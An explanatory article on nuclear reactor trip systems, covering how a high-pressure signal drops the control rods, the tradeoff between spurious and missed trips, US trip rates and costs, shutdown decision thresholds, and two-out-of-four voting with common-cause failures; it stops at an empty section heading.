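# Spurious reactor trips, redundant voting logic and the tradeoff between safety and availability

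## How a reactor shuts itself down and what makes a shutdown unneeded

A nuclear power reactor produces heat through a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and dropping all the rods into the core at once stops the reaction within seconds. This rapid shutdown is called a trip, or scram. An operator can trip the reactor by hand, and a protection system of instruments and circuits trips it automatically when a measured quantity, such as pressure or neutron flux, passes a fixed limit.

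Such a system can fail to stop a reactor that is heading into danger, which may damage the core. It can also stop a reactor that is running normally, which costs the owner electricity sales and puts the plant through an unnecessary disturbance. Designers cannot eliminate both errors, so they must decide how much of one to accept to avoid the other. AI developers that promise to halt training under stated conditions face a similar choice.

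### From sensor to control rods

In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water that cools the core from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds both water and steam, controls that pressure. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a high-pressure signal passes through one common design.

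Normal pressure in that design is 2,235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or roughly 150 atmospheres. It can climb for several reasons, including an uncontrolled withdrawal of control rods, which raises power and heats the water. An Idaho National Laboratory document, *System Description Westinghouse RPS*, lists the high-pressure trip among the defences against that event.

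Ordinary control equipment responds well before the protection system does. The pressure control chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* gives the nominal sequence as pressure rises. Electric heaters in the pressuriser cut back, and the variable ones are fully off at 2,250 psig. Spray valves start to open at 2,260 and are wide open at 2,310, letting in cooler water that condenses some of the steam. At 2,335, two relief valves vent steam into a separate tank. The reactor trips only at 2,385 psig. If the pressure still keeps rising, spring-loaded safety valves open without an electrical signal.

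The trip begins with four pressure transmitters, each at the start of its own channel. A channel is an independent chain of sensor and electronics that casts one vote for or against a trip. In each channel, a comparator called a bistable checks the reading against the setpoint, the value at which the channel votes for a trip. The bistable puts out a steady voltage while the reading is below 2,385 psig, and the voltage falls to zero at or above that pressure.

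That voltage energises one relay in each of two separate logic cabinets, known as train A and train B. When the voltage disappears, both relays release and each opens a contact. If only one channel has tripped, nothing further happens, because current still flows through each cabinet by another path. When a second channel also reads high, the last path breaks. This cuts the current to a coil that holds a large circuit breaker closed, so the breaker opens. The rod drive mechanisms lose power, and the rods fall into the core.

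There are two such breakers in series, one for each train, and either can cut the power alone. Two of the four channels have to signal a trip, which protects against one bad reading. Either train can then carry it out, which protects against a breaker that sticks closed. However, this also means that every rod drops if one coil loses its current for any reason. The NRC names incorrect testing as one such reason.

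### Why a loss of power drops the rods

Electricity holds the rods out of the core, and every step of the trip works by interrupting it. If a shutdown instead required sending a current, a cut cable or a dead battery would leave the reactor unprotected, possibly without anyone noticing until the trip was needed. The NRC describes loss of input power as the protection system's most likely mode of failure, so it makes sense for that failure to end in a shutdown, an approach engineers call fail-safe design.

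The drawback is that a blown fuse, a loose wire and a real overpressure all produce the same zero volts at the relay, so nearly every part between the sensor and the rods can cause a false shutdown signal. The relay version of the Westinghouse system, in a plant with four coolant loops, contains about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts.

Designers prevent some unneeded trips through the power supplies. In the Westinghouse system, each channel has its own source, so losing one source produces only one vote and no trip. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned at the South Texas site, describes batteries that also store enough energy to keep the protection system running through switching disturbances in the plant's electrical yard, which might otherwise cause a scram.

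In the Westinghouse logic, however, a loss of power does not start emergency cooling. The logic has to energise relays to start it, so a dead circuit leaves the pumps and valves as they were. Fail-safe design depends on knowing which state is safe. The safe position for control rods is in the core, but the safe state of a pump or valve can depend on what else is happening in the plant.

### Three kinds of shutdown

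Trips that look identical in a plant's output record can have quite different causes and need different remedies. The following three cases are hypothetical examples based on the Westinghouse design.

Each trip breaker has a bypass breaker that carries the current while technicians test the main one. If a technician puts train A into test while the bypass breaker for train B is still closed, an interlock opens all four breakers to prevent both trains from being disabled together. The rods fall even though the pressure is still 2,235 psig. This is a spurious trip, meaning one that occurs although no monitored quantity has crossed its setpoint. Better procedures or equipment would prevent it.

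A reactor can trip on a true signal when there is no danger. Suppose pressure reaches 2,390 psig, all four channels read it correctly, and the reactor trips, but without the trip the pressure would have peaked at 2,395 psig and come down. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, an earlier training text, gives the system's design pressure as 2,500 psia (which includes atmospheric pressure) and states that the safety valves limit pressure to 2,750 psia. The trip setpoint is about 2,400 psia. The peak would have been about 2,410 psia, some 90 psi below the design pressure.

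The instruments worked, so the trip was not spurious, but it was still unneeded. This wider term covers any trip that was not required to protect the core, including one caused by a setpoint stricter than necessary. Such cases are hard to prove because the trip stops the rise that would have shown whether it was needed, so engineers have to calculate what would have happened. Leftover margin does not by itself show that a setpoint is too strict. According to the South Texas report, the margins around trip settings have to absorb instrument error, slow sensor response and the gradual drift of settings.

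A trip can be needed even when failed control equipment caused the condition that set it off. Suppose the pressure controller, which is not part of the protection system, fails and holds the spray valves open. The cool water keeps condensing steam, and the pressure falls. At 1,865 psig the low-pressure trip shuts the reactor down to keep a film of steam from forming on the hot fuel and insulating it from the water. The pressure really is low, and without the trip the fuel might overheat, so the trip is needed, though it would not have been if the controller had worked.

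Counting this third event as a false alarm would wrongly suggest that the low-pressure trip is too sensitive. Making it less sensitive would remove protection and leave the faulty controller in place. Repairing the controller would prevent the shutdown without reducing safety.

### Missed trips, spurious trips and the setpoint

The opposite of a spurious trip is a missed trip, in which the reactor fails to shut down even though a monitored quantity has crossed its setpoint. An example with one imperfect sensor is enough to show how the two errors are connected.

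Take a pressure sensor whose readings scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 psi. (The scatter is exaggerated, to keep the numbers visible.) In normal operation the true pressure is 2,235 psig. In a serious disturbance it reaches 2,415. For any setpoint between those two values, a trip at 2,235 is spurious and a failure to trip at 2,415 is a miss. The bell curve gives the chance of each error on a single reading:

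| Setpoint (psig) | Spurious call at 2,235 | Missed call at 2,415 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,295 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 2,325 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 2,355 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Raising the setpoint by 30 psi from the middle value makes spurious calls about forty times rarer and missed calls about seventeen times more common. Lowering it has the opposite effect, so moving the setpoint cannot reduce both errors. Halving the sensor's scatter to 15 psi does reduce both, to a chance of about one in a billion each at the middle setpoint. Using several sensors that vote can also help, provided they do not all go wrong together.

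The table does not show how often each kind of error can occur. A reactor spends almost all its time at normal pressure. With one independent reading a second, the middle setpoint would produce about 117 spurious calls on an uneventful day, and the highest setpoint fewer than three. Missed calls matter only during the rare minutes of a real disturbance. If a reading misses the disturbance because of random error, the next one will probably catch it. But if the sensor has drifted or stuck, every later reading will be wrong in the same way, which is one reason plants compare channels with each other and test them regularly.

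The South Texas report repeats the reference design's statement of the compromise in setting a radiation trip, although the South Texas plants do not use that trip. The setting should be far enough above background radiation to avoid spurious scrams, but low enough to detect a large release from the fuel promptly.

Engineers describe this tension as one between safety and availability. For a protection system, safety means shutting the reactor down when necessary. Availability is the share of time in which the plant can produce power, and every unneeded trip reduces it. Unneeded trips also affect safety, because a trip is itself an initiating event, a disturbance that requires other safety equipment to work. Fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, so a tripped reactor still relies on working pumps and valves.

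Even so, designers have good reason to favor tripping. The NRC cites risk calculations for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Sequoyah in Tennessee. Failure of the protection system contributes only 6.3% at Surry and 1.3% at Sequoyah to the accident sequences that end in core damage, because the system seldom fails. But safety depends heavily on the system, since the calculated risk rises by a factor of 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah if the analyst assumes it has failed.

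### What American regulations require

The General Design Criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations set minimum requirements for reactor designs. Criterion 21, on the reliability of protection systems, requires enough redundancy and independence that no single failure results in loss of the protection function. The system must also keep its minimum redundancy when any one component or channel is out of service, unless the designer can show acceptable reliability in some other way. Operators must be able to test the system, channel by channel, while the reactor is running.

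Criterion 23 makes fail-safe design a legal requirement. On disconnection, loss of power, fire, steam or similar conditions, the protection system must go to a safe state or to one that the designer has shown to be acceptable. The second option allows for pumps and valves that need power to act. Criterion 24 requires separation between protection and control, because the two often share sensors. In the Westinghouse plants, the pressure controller uses the reading from one of the protection channels, so one broken transmitter could disturb the pressure and remove a protection vote at the same time. The NRC describes a system that can withstand a further, independent failure in that situation.

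Tolerance of a single failure does not protect against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels at once or makes them give false readings. Four identical sensors with the same manufacturing defect offer much less protection than one would expect from four. Criterion 22 therefore calls for diversity, such as different kinds of component or different principles of operation, as far as practical.

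Standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set more detailed rules, and the version a plant must follow depends largely on the date of its construction permit. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, would add the 2018 edition, which has an explicit clause on common-cause failure that the 1991 edition lacks. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, listed 30 October 2026 for that rule. A broader proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let designers depart from the General Design Criteria without first getting an exemption.

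Criteria 20 to 24 forbid a single failure from preventing a trip, but they contain no rule against a single failure causing one. A design in which any loose wire shut down the reactor could therefore satisfy the single-failure rule. The incentive to avoid such a design comes largely from the cost of unneeded shutdowns.

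## What unneeded shutdowns have cost the American reactor fleet

The average American reactor tripped six or seven times in 1983 and now trips less than once every two years. Each trip still costs the owner roughly a million dollars or more and carries a small chance of leading to an accident. The number of spurious trips a plant should accept depends on how this expense and risk compare with the harm from a missed trip.

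### Trip rates from 1983 to 2026

Eisenhut (1984), in *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics*, reported 499 unplanned trips at 77 reactors, or 6.5 per reactor. San Onofre 3 in California had the most, with 21 trips while running for only a fifth of the year. Plants in their first two years of commercial operation did worst, averaging 14.5 trips.

*Babcock and Wilcox Owners' Group program* gives an industry average of 4.3 trips per plant for 1985. This is much lower than Eisenhut's figure for 1983, but the two may not cover the same events. Eisenhut's figure also drops to 4.3 without manual trips and those below 15% power.

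Later analysts often count trips per critical year, which is 8,760 hours of sustained chain reaction, because a reactor shut down for refuelling cannot trip from power. In 1983 the reactors were critical only 65% of the time, so their rate was about 9.9 trips per critical year.

Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, sorted unplanned trips since 1988 by cause for Idaho National Laboratory. Their largest category, general transients, covers trips whose cause did not directly impair the systems that remove heat after shutdown. In 2022 their rate was 0.37 per critical year for pressurised-water reactors and 0.44 for boiling-water reactors, in which steam from the core drives the turbine directly.

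Between 2013 and 2022, the rate fell for pressurised-water reactors by more than chance is likely to explain (p = 0.009), but it showed no clear trend for boiling-water reactors.

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial log compiled from NRC reports, extends the record to November 2026 and shows an average of 41 trips a year over the last five full years. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) counts 95 reactors in the fleet, so the rate is about 0.43 trips per reactor per year. The log lists only 19 trips for 2026 up to 10 November, a little over half the usual pace.

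| Period | Events | Rate per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | All trips | 6.5 per calendar year |
| 1988–2012 | General transients | 1.16 per critical year |
| 2013–2022 | General transients | 0.48 per critical year |
| 2022 | General transients | 0.40 per critical year |
| 2021–2025 | All trips | 0.43 per calendar year |

In 1983 the protection system initiated 87% of trips and operators the other 13%. NukeWorker's log since 2011 lists 464 automatic trips and 315 manual ones, which puts the operators' share at 40%. Their share rose because automatic trips fell more steeply, from 5.6 per reactor per year to about 0.3, while manual trips fell from 0.9 to roughly 0.2.

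All of these counts involve some judgement. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* notes that event reports do not always make clear whether a reactor was critical or how far operators had planned the shutdown. The NRC also uses different rules for the separate count it keeps to grade plants.

None of the totals separates needed trips from unneeded ones, but Eisenhut's breakdown of causes partly does so for 1983. Equipment faults alone caused 40% of trips, and 18% of those came from spurious signals. Another 47% involved staff activities such as testing and maintenance, and 27% of those were spurious. Spurious trips therefore made up about 20% of the total, or about 100 that year. In most of the others, a monitored quantity really had reached its setpoint.

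In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) found 383 trips between January 2007 and July 2012. They judged that a better system or procedure might have prevented 96 of them. Feedwater controls started 26 of those 96, while faults or errors in the protection system started only 16, mostly during maintenance or testing.

As with a failed pressure controller, a preventable trip may still be needed. Feedwater replaces the water that boils away to make steam, so if a faulty controller cuts the flow, the water level really does fall.

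### How owners reduced the number of trips

In 1985 an industry body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, committed every American nuclear utility to reducing unplanned trips. Much of the work fell to owners' groups, associations of utilities whose reactors came from the same supplier. Their motives were partly commercial. *Westinghouse owner's group trip reduction accomplishments* lists economic benefits alongside reliability and safety.

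The groups began by finding out why reactors were tripping. Owners of boiling-water reactors set up a committee that analysed root causes and arranged for utilities to exchange information, according to *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency*. In 1986 they added studies of system design. The Babcock and Wilcox owners investigated each trip, reviewed one another's findings and recommended repairs. They also tracked whether utilities carried out the recommendations, which put peer pressure on utilities that were slow to act.

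Owners of Westinghouse reactors traced about 40% of automatic trips between 1979 and 1985 to the feedwater system. Some of these trips were unnecessary. *Protection system modifications in Westinghouse pressurized water reactors* describes two ways to prevent them by changing the setpoint for low water level in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils a separate supply of water.

A low-level setpoint is the lowest level that the safety analysis allows plus an allowance for instrument error. If the analysis allows a level of 10% and the instruments could be wrong by 7 percentage points, the reactor must trip at 17%. The first method adjusts the error allowance automatically, so reducing it to 4 points would move the trip to 14%. The second lowers the 10% limit when the reactor is at low power and producing less heat. Either change gives operators more room to recover from a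 feedwater disturbance without breaching the safety limit.

The Electric Power Research Institute, a utility research organisation, supported similar work. *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* describes calculations meant to relax some setpoints and eliminate others. The analysts expected these changes to prevent a significant fraction of trips.

*Analysis of Reactor Trips Originating in Balance of Plant Systems* (Stetson, Gallagher and colleagues, 1990) examined 2,030 event reports from 1984 to 1988 and identified 1,405 trips that began in the balance of plant. This is the equipment outside the reactor system, such as feedwater pumps, the turbine and the generator.

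At 76 reactors licensed before 1983, a group chosen to keep new plants from distorting the trend, balance-of-plant trips fell from 4.4 per critical year in 1984 to about 2.4 in 1988. Across the fleet, the feedwater system accounted for 40% of such trips and the turbine and generator for about 30%. Apart from human error, no single component dominated, so owners had to fix many small problems.

Stetson and colleagues concluded that the owners' groups with aggressive programmes were apparently getting results. The evidence fits that conclusion but does not show how much of the fall in trip rates the programmes caused. Every utility had made the same commitment in 1985, so there was no comparison group. Trip rates also tend to fall as a plant ages and its staff gain experience. In 1983 the newest plants alone raised the fleet average from 5.4 to 6.5, so opening fewer reactors would have caused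 some of the decline.

### The money cost of one trip

The cost of a trip depends mainly on how long the reactor stays down. Quinn and colleagues put the downtime at about two days. Over the last five years, reactors in NukeWorker's log took an average of 11 days to regain 95% power. That average covers all trips, including those that required equipment repairs, so two days is probably the better figure for a false alarm at a healthy plant.

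The official price of the lost electricity comes from the NRC's *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the agency uses to weigh the costs of proposed rules. Its analysts simulated each regional electricity market with and without a given reactor running, then multiplied the rise in the wholesale price by the reactor's output. The estimates for 2020 range from $125 a day for Prairie Island 2 in Minnesota to $69,101 a day for Millstone 3 in Connecticut.

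The simulated price rise also depended on the season. In Texas it was $2.07 per megawatt-hour in summer and $0.41 in winter. The model may not capture the price spikes that follow an unexpected outage.

These figures greatly understate the owner's loss. They count only the change in the market price, but the owner loses the full price of all the electricity the plant fails to sell, minus any savings on fuel. *Costs in Context* (2024), from the American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, gives an average generating cost of $31.76 per megawatt-hour in 2023, including $5.32 for fuel. If the electricity sold for just enough to cover that cost, the owner would lose $26.44 on each unsold megawatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so its owner would lose about $635,000 for each day it was shut down.

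The table gives rough estimates for a single trip.

| Basis of estimate | Two days down | Eleven days down |
|---|---|---|
| NRC price effect, Prairie Island 2 (519 MW) | $250 | $1,400 |
| NRC price effect, Millstone 3 (1,220 MW) | $138,000 | $760,000 |
| Owner's lost income less fuel, 1,000 MW reactor | $1.3 million | $7.0 million |

The eleven-day column overstates the loss because it counts no output until the reactor regains 95% power. However, a high market price would raise the owner's loss in both columns. Neither column includes repair costs.

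If each trip shuts a reactor down for two days and costs $1.3 million, 41 trips a year cost the fleet's owners a little over $50 million. On the same assumptions, the 499 trips in 1983 would have cost about $630 million. Unneeded trips account for only part of each total.

### Why a false shutdown is also a safety risk

After a trip, the plant must switch quickly from making electricity to removing decay heat. Johnson and Ma therefore count unplanned trips as initiating events even when the trip signal was false.

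In a pressurised-water reactor, backup pumps may have to take over supplying feedwater to the steam generators. Most trips do not involve a serious loss of normal cooling. In 2022, Johnson and Ma recorded five losses of main feedwater and two losses of the condenser, which turns exhaust steam back into water. Ma (2024) reported in *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary* that backup feedwater systems became more reliable between 2013 and 2022.

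A reactor trip can become complicated, as one did at the Waterford plant in Louisiana on 21 March 2024. A main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped automatically. The fire also damaged a second transformer, so an emergency diesel generator had to power one set of safety equipment. The feedwater valves then switched to manual control and stayed too far open. The excess water cooled the reactor until falling pressure triggered an emergency cooling signal. Backup feedwater also received a start signal.

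*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a calculated probability of 6 in a million that this event would have ended in core damage, and 4 in a million for a trip at South Texas 1 that July, after the plant lost its outside power supply. An ordinary trip at either plant, with those power supplies intact, should carry less risk than these figures, and could carry much less.

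A small risk per trip can add up across a fleet. If every trip carried Waterford's 6-in-a-million risk of core damage, 41 trips a year would lead to an average of one core-damage accident about every 4,000 years, and 499 trips a year would lead to one about every 330 years.

Stetson and colleagues tested how much the trip rate matters by changing the frequency of balance-of-plant trips in plants' risk calculations. The estimated frequency of core melting differed between good and bad performance by a factor of 2 to 4 for boiling-water reactors, but only 1.1 to 1.3 for pressurised-water reactors. They also looked at 35 events from 1984 to 1986 that had at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. Balance-of-plant problems had started 23 of them.

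Trips also wear out the plant. The sudden change in temperature makes metal parts expand or contract unevenly, and repeated stress can start cracks. Designers therefore assume a maximum number of trips when they calculate how long a component will last, and each trip uses part of that allowance. For example, if a design allowed for 400 trips over 40 years, a reactor that tripped 21 times in one year would use more than two years' share.

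### When an alarm justifies a shutdown

In NRC-sponsored work, Guziel (1983) set out a decision analysis that accounts for the benefits lost when a reactor shuts down. A simple version of such an analysis compares the expected cost of shutting down with the expected cost of continuing to operate.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a false shutdown, and L the added loss if the danger is real and the reactor keeps running. A real emergency may also cause a loss, K, that even a prompt shutdown cannot prevent.

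| | No danger | Real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | C | K |
| Keep running | 0 | K + L |

Shutting down has an expected cost of (1 − p)C + pK. Keeping the reactor running has an expected cost of p(K + L). The term pK appears in both and cancels out, so shutting down is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, the rule is to shut down when

p > C / (C + L).

If a missed danger costs 1,000 times as much as a false shutdown, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. With C at $1.3 million, L would be $1.3 billion. Engineers have to compare p with the threshold beforehand, when they choose the setpoints, because a reactor's protection system does not calculate p each time.

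Under this rule, it can be right to obey an alarm that is usually wrong. Suppose a danger is present in 1 case out of 1,000. A detector catches 99% of real dangers and also gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 99 | 1 |
| No danger | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,098 alarms, 999 (about 91%) are false, because safe cases are so much more common than dangerous ones. Each alarm still has a 9% chance of being real, which is 90 times the threshold. Shutting down at every alarm costs 999C in false shutdowns, while ignoring every alarm would cost 99,000C because 99 real dangers would go unchecked.

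The detector is valuable despite its poor record. Without it, the operator would have to either shut down every time, at a cost of 99,900C, or never shut down, at a cost of 100,000C. With it, 999 false shutdowns and one missed danger cost a total of 1,999C.

In the same example, an owner should not give up even one percentage point of detection to get rid of false alarms. Lowering the detection rate from 99% to 98% would add one missed danger, costing 1,000C, and would save at most 999C even if it eliminated every false alarm. Better sensors or repairs that reduce false alarms without missing more real dangers are worth having if they cost less than they save, whatever the ratio between the cost of a missed danger and that of a false alarm.

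These conclusions depend on how much a missed danger costs relative to a false shutdown. If the ratio were below about ten, ignoring this detector would be cheaper.

### When the shutdown itself is dangerous

So far C has included only lost income and similar costs. If a false shutdown also has a probability r of causing an accident with loss A, its full expected cost is C + rA, and the rule becomes

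p > (C + rA) / (C + rA + L).

L is still the added loss from failing to shut down when there is real danger, minus any risk the shutdown itself would have brought. The next table keeps L at 1,000C and assumes the same loss from an accident caused by a shutdown.

| Chance that a false shutdown causes an accident | Threshold for shutting down |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% |
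| 1 in 10 | 9.2% |

In the last row, the threshold has risen just above 9.0%, the chance that an alarm in the earlier example is real, so acting on that alarm would no longer be right.

Reactor trips are far safer than that. With Waterford's figure of 6 in a million, the threshold in this example would hardly move. The safety cost could still be comparable to the financial one if a core-damage accident cost 100,000 times as much as a trip, or about $130 billion. A risk of 6 in a million would then add 0.6C to the cost of each false shutdown.

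Even someone who cared only about safety would have to set the threshold for a shutdown above zero. If a missed danger were certain to damage the core, and a false trip had a 6 in a million chance of doing so, shutting down would reduce the risk only when p, the probability that the danger was real, was above about 6 in a million.

In 1983, the Westinghouse owners proposed to the NRC changes to the rules for testing the protection system, including how often to test it. According to the NRC's *Issue 112*, the changes would make the trip system slightly less available but should also reduce inadvertent trips. Core melting caused by a failure to scram would become more likely, so the NRC staff had to compare that increase with the risk from inadvertent trips. They accepted the owners' analysis, with limitations.

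## Two-out-of-four voting in a reactor protection system

Moving a trip setpoint makes either spurious trips or missed trips rarer, but makes the other more common. Voting among several channels can make both rarer, because a single faulty instrument can then neither cause a trip nor prevent one. The benefit depends on the number of channels, the number of votes needed for a trip, and how often a single cause makes several channels fail at once.

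### Four channels and six pairs

Combustion Engineering supplied the three reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona, and its protection systems use relays to count votes. The NRC's 2002 *Reliability Study* of these systems traces a signal from the sensors to the control rods.

The system has four channels, A to D, each making ten to sixteen measurements. It takes a two-out-of-four vote on each trip signal, such as high reactor power, low coolant flow or high pressure in the pressuriser.

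When the pressure rises past its setpoint, each channel's bistable operates three relays, one for each of the other channels. Four channels form six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), and each pair has its own circuit, called a logic matrix. A matrix loses power only when both of its channels signal a trip. If A and C signal a trip while B and D do not, only the AC matrix loses power.

One de-energized matrix is enough to trip the reactor. It releases four output relays, each of which cuts the power to one of four trip relays. Each trip relay then opens one circuit breaker in the supply to the rod drives.

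Current reaches the rod drives by two parallel routes, each with two breakers in series. Opening either breaker interrupts its route, but the rods drop only when both routes are interrupted. One breaker opening by accident therefore does not drop the rods, although it would in the Westinghouse design. If one breaker sticks closed, the rods can still drop because the other breaker on its route can open.

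Adding breakers does not necessarily make the system more reliable. Ten of the fifteen Combustion Engineering reactors in the study had eight breakers. The analysts calculated a failure probability of 1.0 in a million for that arrangement and 0.71 in a million for the four breakers at Palo Verde, because eight breakers can fail in more combinations that leave the rods energised.

Digital systems exchange votes as data. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a design in which four instruments measure reactor pressure at separate places, each on its own line. Each channel compares its reading with the setpoint and sends the result to all four divisions of the trip logic. Each division takes its own two-out-of-four vote, and a further vote among the divisions determines whether the reactor scrams.

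These exchanges could let a fault spread from one channel to another. To prevent this, the Korean prototype in *Digital System Reliability Test for the Evaluation of Safety Critical Software*, by Shin, Nam and colleagues, sends its votes through fibre-optic cable, which does not conduct electricity. The South Texas design also puts the trip logic in four separate steel cabinets, so that a fire in one cannot disable the others.

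### How the voting rule changes the two errors

Let q be the chance that one channel fails to call for a trip when the monitored quantity has crossed its setpoint. Let p be the chance that it votes falsely in a given period. For now, we assume that channels fail independently and that any two false votes in the same period overlap.

If either of two channels can trip the reactor (one-out-of-two), a missed trip requires both to fail, which has a probability of q². A false trip requires only one false vote, so its probability is about 2p. If both channels must agree (two-out-of-two), the probability is about 2q for a missed trip and p² for a false one.

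Two-out-of-three logic misses a trip when any two channels fail. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a missed trip is about 3q². Two false votes cause a false trip, which has a probability of about 3p².

Two-out-of-four logic can still trip the reactor with two failed channels, so a missed trip requires three failures. There are four possible combinations of three failed channels, so the probability of a missed trip is about 4q³. A false trip still takes only two false votes, but four channels form six pairs, one for each logic matrix at Palo Verde, so the probability of a false trip is about 6p².

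Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, illustrates the general relationship with two safety valves on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the pair protects the pipeline well. But either can also stop the flow by closing by mistake, so avoiding a false shutdown requires both to behave. In general, if a system needs M votes out of N to trip, M false votes will trip it, while N − M + 1 failures will prevent a trip. The approximate probabilities are

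missed trip: C(N, N − M + 1) × q^(N − M + 1)

false trip: C(N, M) × p^M

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k channels from n.

The following table gives the results for p = q = 0.01, a deliberately high value.

| Votes needed | Missed trips per million real demands | False trips per million periods |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One out of two | 100 | 19,900 |
| Two out of two | 19,900 | 100 |
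| Two out of three | 298 | 298 |
| Two out of four | 4 | 592 |

Two-out-of-three logic reduces both missed and false trips by a factor of more than 30 compared with a single channel. Two-out-of-four logic adds a fourth channel, which cuts missed trips by another factor of 75 but doubles false trips.

The fourth channel prevents 294 missed trips per million demands and adds 294 false trips per million periods, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often real demands occur. If there is one real demand per period, it is worthwhile whenever a missed trip costs more than a false one. If there is one every 100 periods, a missed trip has to cost at least 100 times as much. Four channels would still be the better choice in the earlier example, where a missed trip cost 1,000 times as much. A fourth channel also leaves three in service when technicians bypass one for testing.

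### When one cause affects every channel

The calculation so far leaves out common-cause failures. The beta-factor model adds them by assuming that a share β of each channel's failures hits all the channels at once, while the rest occur independently. For two-out-of-four logic, the probability of a missed trip becomes approximately

4[(1 − β)q]³ + βq.

With β = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the first term is about 3 in a million and the second is 500 in a million, for a total of about 5 in 10,000. This is more than 100 times the result for independent channels. The following figures apply the same β to false votes.

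| Votes needed | Missed trips per million real demands | False trips per million periods |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One out of two | 590 | 19,400 |
| Two out of two | 19,400 | 590 |
| Two out of three | 769 | 769 |
| Two out of four | 503 | 1,034 |
| Two out of five | 500 | 1,385 |

The fourth channel now reduces missed trips by only about a third, but that is still 266 fewer per million demands, so it may be worth having. A fifth channel would prevent only 3 more missed trips per million demands and would add about 350 false trips per million periods.

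Adding identical channels cannot reduce the chance of a missed trip below βq, which is one-twentieth of the single-channel figure when β = 0.05. Halving β would reduce missed trips in the four-channel system from 503 to about 254 per million, a larger reduction than any number of extra channels could achieve.

Real components show the same pattern. The NRC study estimates that a single Combustion Engineering bistable fails on about 500 demands in a million. If bistables failed independently, the chance of three out of four failing would be about 1 in 2 billion. The study's estimate for a common-cause failure of three out of four is 7.2 in a million, about 14,000 times higher.

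The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects either one channel or all of them. Most American reactor risk models use more detailed methods, according to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*. One of these, the alpha-factor model, estimates separately how often a failure event involves one component, two, three and so on.

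Two-out-of-four logic can still trip the reactor if a shared cause disables two channels, but a shared cause that makes two channels vote falsely will trip it. With one channel in bypass, losing two of the remaining three bistables is enough to prevent a trip, and the NRC's analysts estimated the probability of this happening through a common cause at 26 in a million. The simple beta-factor model would give the same common-cause term for three channels as for four.

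### How common-cause failures happened

In the 1960s, analysts relied heavily on redundancy. They expected a disturbance to coincide with a failure to scram less than once in a million years at any one reactor, so American plants did not have to be designed for it. In 1969 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the regulator, warned that a common cause might make protection systems much less reliable than analysts had assumed.

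Two events in the early 1980s supported the warning. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama failed to insert fully. The NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* lists the event among problems with the scram discharge volume, the space that receives water from the rod drives during a scram. If this space is already full, the rods cannot insert properly. Extra sensors would not have helped, because the fault was downstream of the voting logic.

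In 1983 the trip breakers at Salem 1 in New Jersey failed to open automatically. The trip signal cut power to each breaker's undervoltage coil, which should have opened the breaker but did not. Each breaker also had a shunt coil, which opens the breaker when powered, but the automatic signal did not operate it. According to the NRC study, automatic operation of the shunt coils would have prevented the failures.

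The NRC then recommended connecting the automatic signal to the shunt coils and improving breaker maintenance. Based on data up to 1982, the chance of a Westinghouse trip breaker failing was estimated at about 4 in 1,000. The later study's estimate for a breaker with both devices was 18 in a million. The effect of the second coil cannot be separated from that of better maintenance using these data.

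Maintenance can introduce the same error into several redundant channels. Eide (2016), in *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability*, describes technicians who used the wrong instrument to check the setpoints for high water level in a pressuriser. The first channel wrongly appeared to be out of calibration, so they reset it and returned it to service. When the second channel also appeared to be wrong, they became suspicious and checked the instrument. Otherwise they could have put incorrect setpoints into all three channels, and the vote could not have corrected the error.

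The same technicians had a chance to notice the mistake because they worked on one channel at a time. For 30 hours, though, the first channel could not perform its safety function.

In most common-cause events, the components had deteriorated but could still work. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* attributes 80% of common-cause events across all suppliers to normal wear or to equipment outside its specified limits, 7% to design and manufacturing faults, and 6% to human error. In the Combustion Engineering plants, tests and routine inspections found nearly all component failures. Real trips revealed only two, and neither had a common cause.

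### Measured reliability of protection systems

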